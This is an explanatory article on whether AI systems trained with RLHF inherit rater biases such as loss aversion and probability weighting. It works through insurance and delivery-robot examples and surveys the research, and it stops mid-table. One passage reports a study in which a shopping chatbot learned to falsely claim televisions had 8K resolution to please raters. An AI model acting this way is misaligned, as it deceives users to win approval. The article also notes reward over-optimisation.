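# Do AI systems trained on human judgements inherit human decision biases?

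## How do AI systems learn a goal from human judgements?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two pieces of behaviour, such as two chatbot answers or two video clips of a simulated robot, and mark the better one. A computer uses many such comparisons to learn how to score behaviour numerically, and further training pushes the system toward behaviour that scores well. Engineers use RLHF when they cannot write the goal as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can recognise one next to a worse one.

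The goal an AI system learns therefore depends on how well people judge, and psychologists have found since the 1970s that people misjudge in regular ways. For example, people give a small stated risk more weight than its probability warrants, and they feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Depending on how it is trained, an AI system might learn these errors along with people's preferences.

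### From a comparison to a trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to insure a phone for a year. Insurance costs $30, a replacement phone costs $400, and 5% of such phones break within the year. Answer A advises against buying insurance, because going without it costs $20 a year on average (5% of $400). Answer B advises buying it. These sums are small for the user, who on reflection would care only about the average cost, so A is the better answer.

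RLHF begins with raters. A rater reads two answers and picks one, and the choice is recorded as a preference label. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who brought the method to modern neural networks, showed raters pairs of clips one to two seconds long (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). The raters took only three to five seconds over each pair, and about an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

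The next step is to fit a reward model to the labels. A reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that gives each answer a score. Fitting means adjusting the network until the answers raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Ouyang and colleagues penalised the network for each pair by −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. The label doesn't include the rater's reason, so a vote for answer B looks the same whether the rater thought hard about the user's finances, misread the price, or was frightened by the 5%.

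The last step is to train the policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do or say. The policy produces answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater reads these answers. The policy can drift toward answers that score well without being good, so Ouyang and colleagues also penalised it for moving far from the model they had started with.

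This recipe is now only part of how a chatbot learns to behave. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he revised in November 2026, describes RLHF alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. In his account, RLHF mainly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He calls preference labels a "proxy signal" for rewards that nobody can write down. He also notes, in the edition published by Manning, that AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation.

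### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, the fitting procedure needs an assumption about how choices arise. Nearly all RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably a person's choices follow differences in reward. The table gives the chance that a rater picks A when A is better by one or by two units of reward.

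| β | A better by 1 | A better by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and the probability that the rater picks the better answer approaches 1 as β increases. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

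Only the product of β and the reward difference enters the formula. Raters with β = 2 and a difference of 1 choose A 88% of the time, and so do raters with β = 1 and a difference of 2, so the labels alone cannot tell the two cases apart. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β takes some calibration case in which the reward is already known, and the common practice is simply to set it to 1. A wrong guess has a cost. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is especially harmful, which makes sense: if the fitting procedure treats raters as nearly infallible, it has to explain each careless click by a real difference in reward. (Ouyang and colleagues also use the letter β for the strength of their penalty on drift, an unrelated quantity.)

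The logistic shape comes from a model of human error described in the survey. Each option has a true utility, but the person perceives it with a random disturbance added and picks whichever option looks best at that moment. If the disturbances follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the formula above. In this model, people err often, but no more in one direction than in the other.

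### Why noise washes out and a distortion stays

Suppose answer A is better by 1 and β is 1. An error-prone but even-handed rater then picks A 73% of the time. Ten labels could easily split five to five. With 100 labels, the observed share will usually fall within about 4 percentage points of 73%, and with 10,000, within about half a point. Working backwards from 73% with the Bradley–Terry formula gives the correct reward difference of 1, so the errors have cancelled out.

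Even random errors that the fitting procedure doesn't account for do limited harm here. Christiano and colleagues assumed a constant 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice. Such mistakes would lower the share of answers favouring A from 73% to 71%. A fitting procedure that ignored them would estimate the difference between A and B as 0.89 instead of 1, but would still rank A higher.

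A distortion is a systematic difference between a person's judgement and what they would endorse on reflection. Suppose the raters overweight the 5% risk, so that B seems better to them by half a unit. They then pick A only 38% of the time. With 10,000 labels, the fitted difference settles at −0.5, give or take 0.02, and more labels would narrow that margin without correcting the distortion.

High agreement among raters doesn't protect against bias, because people who share a bias agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which is some evidence of how noisy their judgements were but almost no evidence of how biased they were.

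In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) observe that most work on learning from human feedback treats people as noisy but unbiased. They write that "This model is, of course, wrong", but explain that its appeal is that simple models of people keep the learning problem tractable. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) likewise criticise the use of a fixed β because it treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. They assume instead that people hold true preferences, which a bias can hide in the preferences they express. This assumption is contestable, but the word "distortion" has no meaning without something like it.

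However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also finds that a noisy-rational model with a well-estimated β can approximate many known systematic biases, which improves the inferred reward. A lower β makes the fitted reward depend less on each doubtful choice, and this can help a good deal when other evidence is available. But in the phone example the labels are the only evidence, and no positive value of β turns a majority for B into a higher score for A.

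### Prospect theory, a model of distorted choice under risk

Predicting which way raters will err requires a model of their errors. The best-known model for choices under risk began with *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979). Kahneman and Tversky argued that people do not follow expected utility theory, the standard account until then, in which a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Later work mostly uses cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a version from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992).

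CPT starts from a reference point, often the person's present situation, and counts outcomes as gains or losses from there, where expected utility theory would look at total wealth. A value function v then turns each gain or loss x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes the curve flatten farther from zero, so the step from $0 to $100 feels larger than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. The factor 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A λ of 1 would mean no loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects showed loss aversion directly when they wanted a possible gain of about $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100.

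Probabilities get a similar treatment. A weighting function w replaces each stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Working the formula through gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.85 |

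The weighting function w gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. When a gamble has several possible gains, the theory applies w to the probability of winning at least a given amount, which is why it is called "cumulative". For example, if a die pays $2, $4 or $6 for rolling that number, the $6 gets the weight w(1/6) and the $4 gets w(1/3) − w(1/6). The 1992 version of the theory introduced this method because the 1979 version, which transformed each probability separately, could rank a gamble above one that was plainly better.

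In the phone example, the formulas give paying $30 for certain a value of about −45. Losing $400 has a value of about −439, which comes to −49 when multiplied by the weight 0.11. Buying the insurance therefore has the less negative value, so a rater with these parameters leans toward answer B, and would do so up to a price of about $33 for cover worth $20. This preference comes from probability weighting. With the true 5% in place of 0.11, the risk would have a value of only −22 and the rater would choose A. Loss aversion doesn't affect the ranking, because both options are losses and λ multiplies them equally. It matters when a choice mixes gains with losses.

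Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from a small experiment with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, the students chose on a computer between gambles and sure amounts. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately and reported the medians. When the same gamble came up again in a later session, the cash values implied by the students' choices correlated at only 0.55 on average. Yet with probabilities of one half or more, all 25 students mostly avoided risk when choosing among gains and mostly sought it among losses. Averaging would remove the noise between sessions but not this distortion.

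The weighting formula fits well only between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that outside that range, people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. The curve therefore can't reliably predict how a rater will treat a one-in-a-million disaster. Researchers also dispute how well the median figures apply to other people and other stakes.

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) includes ordinary expected value as a special case. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the value and weighting functions leave their inputs unchanged, the formula returns the plain average. Researchers who study reward learning can therefore use one set of equations to describe both undistorted and distorted raters. Prashanth and colleagues used CPT as the goal for a system that controls traffic signals, and some later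 researchers have deliberately built prospect theory into the training loss of language models.

### Labels, reward model, behaviour

A claim that an AI system has inherited a human bias may be about the labels, the reward model or the policy, and each needs a separate test.

The labels are distorted if raters choose B more often than they would on reflection. An experimenter can check this without training anything, for instance by describing the same risk to raters in two ways and comparing their choices. The reward model is distorted if it scores B above A, and especially if it scores needless insurance higher in cases that no rater saw. The experimenter can test this by giving it pairs of answers and comparing the scores. To test the policy, the experimenter can ask the finished chatbot about the phone and see what it advises.

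Distorted labels need not produce a distorted reward model. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training group 72.4% of the time, and those of raters outside it 69.6%, so the scores miss much of what influences raters, whether random or systematic. A distortion found in only a few comparisons about risk could have no effect on the reward model if thousands of other comparisons are about tone and formatting. It could also affect scores on other topics, if the network learns to score cautious-sounding advice higher in general.

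We also can't assume that the policy inherits the reward model's biases unchanged. The penalty on drift keeps the policy near its starting point, and training on checkable tasks may pull it elsewhere. Optimisation can also exaggerate a small error in the scores, because it pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe this over-optimisation as a known problem. They also complain that developers had seldom released reward models or evaluated them rigorously, which makes the reward model the hardest part of the process for outsiders to examine.

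A biased chatbot didn't necessarily get its bias from raters. One that recommends the $30 phone insurance may have learned to do so from them, or from the enormous amount of human writing it was trained on, much of it by people who insure their phones. Horter and colleagues note that language models can pick up human biases both from the text they first learn from and from the later training that turns them into assistants. To show that a bias came from the preference labels, a researcher has to compare the model before and after that later training, or change the labels and see whether the behaviour changes.

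## How would a distorted judgement become a distorted reward?

A rater may reject a risky option because the possible harm would be very bad, or because they give a small probability too much weight. The preference label is the same either way. Most reward learners use an expected-utility model, in which people weight outcomes by their true probabilities. Under that model, the rater's caution can only mean that they consider the harm very bad, so if they actually overweighted its probability, the learned reward will overstate how bad the harm is.

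### Pricing a collision

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a busy lobby. The direct route either saves g seconds or, with probability p, leads the robot to bump into someone, which is as bad as a delay of C seconds. Waiting until the lobby clears saves no time and hurts nobody. Raters read descriptions of both options, including the numbers, and choose one. On reflection, they would set C at 100 and weight a bump by its true probability. At p = 1%, the direct route would then be worth taking whenever it saves more than about one second.

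These raters don't choose as they would on reflection, however. They follow cumulative prospect theory (CPT), with standing still as their reference point. To keep the algebra short, we can leave out the curvature of the value function, so that a gain counts at face value and a loss at λ times face value. The direct route then has a subjective value of

w⁺(1 − p) × g − λ × w⁻(p) × C

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. Standing still has a value of 0, so the raters are indifferent when

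w⁺(1 − p) × g = λ × w⁻(p) × C

An experimenter can find this point by varying g until the raters split evenly. In the Bradley–Terry model an even split means equal rewards. The expected-utility learner uses the true probabilities, so it takes the same split to mean

(1 − p) × g = p × Ĉ

where Ĉ is its estimate of C. Solving the raters' equation for g and substituting the result into the learner's equation gives

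Ĉ = C × λ × w⁻(p) × (1 − p) / (p × w⁺(1 − p))

With the 1992 parameters, the raters want to save 9.8 seconds before they accept a 1% risk. The learner concludes that a bump is as bad as a delay of 969 seconds, which is 9.7 times too high. At a 50% risk the raters want to save 243 seconds, and the estimate is 2.4 times too high. The overestimate is the product of three factors:

| Risk p | Loss aversion: λ | Weight on the collision: w⁻(p) / p | Weight on success: (1 − p) / w⁺(1 − p) | Estimated cost ÷ true cost |
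|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25 | 3.97 | 1.09 | 9.7 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 2.23 | 1.20 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 1.70 | 1.26 | 4.8 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.91 | 1.19 | 2.4 |

Loss aversion multiplies the estimate by the same amount at every level of risk, so the variation comes almost entirely from the weight raters give the collision, which is four times too large at 1% risk and slightly too small at 50%. Even raters with no loss aversion (λ = 1) would lead the learner to overestimate the harm of a collision by a factor of 4.3 at 1% risk, but only 1.1 at 50%.

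The figure for 1% is rough. If we restore the exponent of 0.88 in the value function, it drops to 7.1, and the figure for 50% rises to 2.7. The weighting formula also fits poorly below 5%, so we can check the result against the raw answers of Tversky and Kahneman's students. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to losing $14 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to losing $3. If we replace the formula with these answers and the students' answers about 99% chances of winning the same sums, the overestimate is a factor of 8.3 for $400 and 3.6 for $200.

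### One penalty for every risk

If every training question has the same p, no one can detect the error from the labels. The learner's inflated cost reproduces the raters' choices at that p for every value of g, so a test on new questions with the same p would show a perfect fit. The error matters when a planner, the part of the robot that picks a route, uses the learned cost at other probabilities. The table shows how many seconds the direct route must save before the robot takes it.

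| | 1% risk | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raters would want on reflection | 1.0 | 11 | 100 |
| What raters in fact choose | 9.8 | 54 | 243 |
| Robot trained on 1% risks | 9.8 | 108 | 969 |
| Robot trained on 10% risks | 4.9 | 54 | 484 |
| Robot trained on 50% risks | 2.5 | 27 | 243 |

A robot trained on 1% risks is far too timid at a 10% risk. It waits unless crossing would save 108 seconds, which is about ten times the saving the raters would require on reflection and twice what they require even with their distortion. A robot trained on 50% risks will cross at a 1% risk to save three seconds. The raters would call that reckless, because their distorted judgement requires a saving of nearly ten seconds, but on reflection they would find the robot slightly too cautious. Their complaints would therefore push the engineers in the wrong direction, towards more caution.

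Mixing the probabilities doesn't solve this, because no single collision penalty fits choices at both 1% and 50%. The learner arrives at a compromise between 969 and 243 that depends on the mix, and treats the remaining mismatch as noise. So an engineer who adds more dangerous scenes to the training questions to make the robot safer would instead lower the collision penalty it learns.

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a person's reward from their actions instead of from preference labels. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) point out that standard methods assume the person maximises the average return, so the person's attitude to risk is captured only indirectly, through the reward. They propose learning this attitude separately, as a utility function applied to the total reward.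 However, they prove that two different utility functions can explain the same behaviour in one environment but predict different behaviour when the probabilities change. Watching the person in several environments reduces this ambiguity.

Some researchers give an agent human distortions on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) trained agents to minimise a CPT-based cost while avoiding obstacles, aiming to mimic a human user. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) developed a more general training method for CPT goals, assuming that the designer already knows the value and weighting functions from surveys or earlier studies. Such an agent separates how bad a collision is from how much weight its probability gets, and applies the weighting afresh to each new risk.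 In the lobby, it would make the same choices as the raters at risks of 1%, 10% and 50%. The expected-utility learner's robot matches them only at the probability it was trained on, so it has inherited an inaccurate version of their bias.

### Certain outcomes and pure losses

Probability weighting has no effect when outcomes are certain, because the weighting functions leave 0 and 1 unchanged. Raters who compare two finished video clips, one with a collision and one without, have no stated probability to misjudge. Similarly, Lazzati and Metelli prove that in their model, a person's attitude to risk doesn't change which behaviour is best when every action has a certain outcome.

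Loss aversion can distort judgements even when outcomes are certain, if raters weigh losses and gains separately. Suppose the robot is certain to bump someone and to save 150 seconds. A rater who first subtracts 100 for the bump sees a net gain of 50 and approves. A rater who weighs the two separately sees a loss of 225 against a gain of 150 and disapproves. The learner would infer a collision penalty of 225 from raters of the second kind. Tversky and Kahneman's formulas deal with sums of money, where netting is natural, and don't cover how a person combines a bump with time saved.

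When every outcome is a loss, λ cancels, as it did in the phone example. Suppose the robot must choose between a certain delay of s seconds and a probability p of a collision. The raters are indifferent when λ × s = λ × w⁻(p) × C, and the learner sets s = p × Ĉ, so Ĉ is w⁻(p) / p times C. This ratio is 4.0 when p is 1% and 1.7 when p is 10%. Above about 38% it falls below 1, and the learner underestimates how bad a collision is.

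Whether a question involves gains or only losses can depend on its wording. In the original lobby example, raters might treat an uneventful crossing, rather than standing still, as normal. Waiting is then a certain loss of g seconds, and a collision is a loss of g + C. With the same parameters, the overestimate at a 1% risk falls from 9.7 times to 4.1 times, even though the robot, the lobby and the true cost haven't changed.

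There is some evidence that people behave this way when only losses are at stake. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turns yellow. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and bring a smaller fine. When the light had a 5% chance of turning red, the ticket cost $25 on average and stopping was the worse choice, but most participants stopped. With linear values, the 1992 weighting formula treats a 5% chance of a $500 ticket as equal to a certain loss of $56, so it predicts that a driver would stop even if the fine for being late were $50.

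Kwon and colleagues then fitted two models to the choices, CPT and a noisily rational model that works like the Bradley–Terry model. The two predicted equally well when the light had a 95% chance of turning red and stopping was the right choice. At 5%, CPT predicted much better. The noisily rational model had to take the fines as given, and with fixed rewards it can't predict that a majority will choose the worse option. The closest it can come is an even split. A reward learner in RLHF can change the rewards, so it could fit the same choices by learning a penalty larger than $500 for the ticket, which would be a distorted reward.

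When one option was far better than the other, the participants chose it 93% of the time. But a reward learner can infer little from these easy choices about exactly how bad a harm is. It gets most of that information from choices between options of similar value, where the distortion matters most.

### An experiment with simulated users

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reward learner makes the wrong assumption about risk. They used a two-dimensional simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. Equations, rather than people, generated all the preference labels.

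In each scene the robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down, stopping or turning left. Tung and colleagues simulated each action 50 times, with the pedestrians reacting differently from run to run, and treated the 50 results as the action's possible outcomes. They described each result by five features: the robot's progress, the number of collisions, how far pedestrians had to deviate, the closest distance to a pedestrian and the smoothness of the path. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features, with the largest weights on progress (0.30) and collisions (−0.25).

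Some simulated users compared pairs of actions by expected utility, and others used CPT with one of two risk profiles. The milder profile used Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, including a λ of 2.25, while the stronger one raised λ to 3 and distorted probabilities more. Tung and colleagues replaced the 1992 weighting formula with one that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). With 50 simulated runs, the smallest risk that can appear is 1 in 50, or 2%. The milder profile treats a 2% chance of the worst loss as about 8%, and the stronger one as about 14%. The experiment therefore involves substantial overweighting, but it can't represent a collision that happens once in a thousand trips.

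Two learners then estimated the reward from the comparisons, both using the Bradley–Terry model. The expected-utility learner estimated only the five feature weights. The CPT learner also estimated the user's risk parameters, an approach that *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) had explored for learning from demonstrations. Tung and colleagues tested both learners on scenes that had not appeared in training and scored them by regret, which is how much worse the learner's chosen action was than the one the simulated user would choose.

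When users followed CPT, the CPT learner did substantially better than the expected-utility learner under both risk profiles. Its regret fell steadily as the number of labels grew and stayed below the expected-utility learner's.

With expected-utility users, the simpler learner did better. The CPT learner could in principle have found the right answer, since CPT includes expected utility as a special case. But it had to estimate the risk parameters from the same labels, and Tung and colleagues suggest that the unneeded flexibility made it learn less efficiently. An engineer who wrongly assumes that raters are biased can therefore end up with a learner that does worse than the simpler one.

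The experiment is stronger evidence about the robot's choices than about the reward it learned. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner explains risk-sensitive choices by distorting the reward, but they report regret, not how far the learned weights were from the true ones. They also measure regret against what the user would choose, which for a CPT user is the distorted choice, so a robot that had the right weights and planned with true probabilities would sometimes disagree with the user. Low regret therefore shows that the robot agrees with the user's choices, which may differ from what the user would endorse on reflection.

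The test also favoured the CPT learner, because the simulated users followed the equations it assumed, which real people may not do. In a second study by Kwon and colleagues, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups. They could build a stable tower for 20 points or an unstable one that earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth slightly more on average (21 points), yet most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable one. With the 1992 parameters, CPT predicts the opposite choice. It values the unstable tower at 15.7 and the stable one at 14.0, because it weights the 20% chance of success as 26%. Kwon and colleagues' CPT model predicted the participants' choices well only because they fitted its parameters to those choices.

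These participants learned the odds from five videos of each tower, in which the unstable tower stayed up only once, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students read theirs as percentages. People who learn about a rare event from experience may give it too little weight. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), which used a different family of risk models from CPT, reports that a risk-sensitive model captured participants' driving better than a risk-neutral one, especially where collisions were possible. So there is good reason to doubt that people are risk-neutral when they deal with robots, but much less reason to trust any particular set of parameters.

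### Hidden gambles in text

Many chatbot answers are gambles, though the raters comparing them rarely see the probabilities. Suppose a user asks what to do about a sore knee. Answer A recommends a common anti-inflammatory pill, which would help most people but give a few a bleeding ulcer. Answer B recommends rest and a cold pack, which is safer but helps less. Which answer is better depends on how likely the ulcer is and how bad it would be.

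Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, show how easily such risks go unnoticed. They studied 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had another language model score the safety of the replies. It rated roughly one in five conversations as high-risk. When they also gave it what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness, it rated about one in four of the conversations that had looked safe as unsafe for that user. Fasting, for example, is a small risk for a healthy adult but a serious one for somebody with an ulcer or an eating disorder. The study relied on a model's ratings of risk and did not measure actual harm. But a rater who sees only one exchange also lacks the user's history, and so has to judge advice to fast without knowing how risky it is for the person asking.

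*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method for language models on prospect theory's value function but leaves out the weighting function, because "humans do not see the full probability distribution of an LLM". This is a good reason to ignore probability weighting when the uncertainty is about which answer the model will produce, since a rater sees only one or two answers and has no probabilities to distort. But it doesn't cover uncertainty about what happens to a user who follows the answer, such as the risk of an ulcer.

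Even so, the figures from the lobby example apply at best to answers that state their risks, such as "about 1 in 100 people who take this develop an ulcer", because Tversky and Kahneman's formulas describe people who were told the probabilities. If the answer doesn't mention ulcers, the rater has to think of them and guess how common they are, and may well give them no weight. In Lepel and Barakat's worked example about pain treatment, a patient may overweight or underweight the chance of an opioid overdose.

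Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give an example of raters who worry too little. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a language model acting as both shopper and rater. When the rater gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, eventually below that of buying nothing. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, satisfaction and real value rose together. The raters were judging a prospect, as in the lobby, but the chatbot's answer had made them too optimistic, so their error did not require anything like the 1992 weighting curve.

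The learner in the lobby example had to assign a bump a single penalty and use it at every probability, but a reward model for text scores the whole answer, with no separate entries for outcomes and probabilities. If raters punish a stated 1% risk much too heavily and a stated 50% risk only slightly too heavily, a large enough network can learn both reactions. A chatbot trained on its scores would then copy the raters' weighting of risk, much like an agent deliberately built to follow CPT. In the lobby, an engineer could expose the error by changing the probability and seeing the robot's choices differ from its raters' judgements. That test wouldn't reveal the chatbot's distortion, because its choices would match its raters' judgements at every probability.

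## Do people who judge AI behaviour misjudge it systematically?

The raters in the lobby example have the risk attitudes of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students. Later research confirms that people are on average loss averse and misweight stated probabilities, but the size of both effects varies with the person and the method. People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they are told its probability, but too little when they learn about it from experience. Far fewer researchers have studied people giving feedback on AI. They have found that some raters contradict themselves and some hold mistaken beliefs, but they have hardly looked at how raters treat losses and probabilities.

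### How large are loss aversion and probability weighting?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.96, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Two earlier meta-analyses produced lower estimates, according to a comparison in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). Neumann and Böckenholt estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of how shoppers choose brands. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles that mix gains and losses. The table shows how much the lobby robot's learner would overestimate the harm of a bump at each value, if raters read about a 1% risk and weight probabilities by the 1992 formula.

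| Source of λ | λ | Estimated cost ÷ true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 9.7 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 8.4 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 1.49 to 1.73 | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | 5.6 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | 4.3 |

Some psychologists doubt that loss aversion is a general trait. Gal and Rucker argue that it appears in some environments and not in others. Yechiam and Hochman reviewed 24 studies that offered people an equal chance of winning or losing the same amount, and only four found loss-averse choices on average. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019), who defend loss aversion, think it probably has several causes. They say it should increase with age and decrease with experience if people construct their preferences while choosing. An experienced rater might then show less of it than a new one. Chapman and colleagues found that about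 a quarter of college-aged laboratory subjects weight gains more than equal losses. We therefore can't assume that a particular group of raters has a λ near 2.

The evidence for probability weighting is more consistent. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, analysed 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. They measured how strongly people respond to differences in stated probability, with 1 meaning a full response. The mean was 0.68, and they put a 99% probability on a new study finding a value below 1. About a quarter of the estimates use this weighting formula:

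w / (1 − w) = δ × (p / (1 − p))^γ

With the average parameters Imai and colleagues report (γ = 0.68 and δ = 0.98), a stated probability of 1% gets a weight of 4.1%, and a stated 5% gets 11.7%. These are close to the 1992 weights for losses, 4.0% and 11.1%.

However, the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers ask. People respond less to probabilities when they fill in a list of choices than when they choose once between two options, as RLHF raters do. In some list formats, though, they respond too strongly. Imai and colleagues warn that other differences between the studies could explain this pattern, and the study characteristics they recorded together account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's sensitivity to probabilities.

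Some experiments suggest that probability weighting may be a response to difficult arithmetic rather than an attitude to risk. Oprea found the same pattern in choices that were equally complicated but involved no risk. Oprea and Vieider found that it disappeared when people saw sample outcomes as well as the stated odds. A rater might therefore misweight a 1% risk in one labelling interface but not in another.

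### Rare failures learned from experience

Psychologists call a choice a decision from description when people are told the odds, such as the chance of a side effect listed in a drug leaflet. In a decision from experience, such as when to cross a busy street, people have no stated odds and rely on what has happened before. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), found that people who learn from experience underweight rare events. *Beware of black swans* adds that in extreme cases they ignore such events completely.

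Suppose people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Both options have an average loss of 1 point. At first people tend to accept the certain loss, as probability weighting predicts, but within five rounds of seeing the results they come to prefer the gamble.

Researchers disagree about why people underweight rare events. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Fox and Hadar's explanation that people take small samples, which often contain no rare events. For example, someone who samples a 5% event ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events by more than small samples can explain. Both accounts predict that raters will worry too little about failures they seldom see.

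Suppose that each rater watches 50 clips of the robot taking the direct route across the lobby, which saves half a second but has a 1% risk of a bump. On reflection, the raters would want to save about a full second to accept that risk. But 61% of them will have seen no bump, so to them the direct route seems to save time without any risk. The raters' estimates of the risk are correct on average, but most are too low, and the majority votes for the direct route. A learner that knows the true risk would conclude that a bump is less bad than a 50-second delay, when it is really as bad as a 100-second delay. If the same people had instead read about the 1% risk, the learner would have put the equivalent delay at 969 seconds.

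This is an inference from experiments with money, in which people saw the result of each choice. People who rate chatbot answers may not see the results of the advice they rate. A rater could read hundreds of answers recommending an anti-inflammatory pill without learning that one user developed an ulcer.

Loss aversion may be stronger when people learn the payoffs by repeated experience. Busch and Pachur report this in *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice?*, after reanalysing all the comparable datasets and running a large new study. Critics had argued the opposite, that loss aversion often shrinks or vanishes with experience. If Busch and Pachur are right, a rater may give too little weight to the chance of a failure but react more strongly to one that does happen.

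### Raters who contradict themselves

An AI developer could also get misleading labels if a rater has no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for signs of this in two public datasets, PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, which contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

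By this rule, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, much higher than the overall 20%, which suggests that the raters who contributed the most pairs were more consistent than the rest.

Some of these differences could reflect real differences between similar prompts. But in 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person's scores for an identical answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

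| Type of response | Share of the 44 cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 57% | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 32% | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
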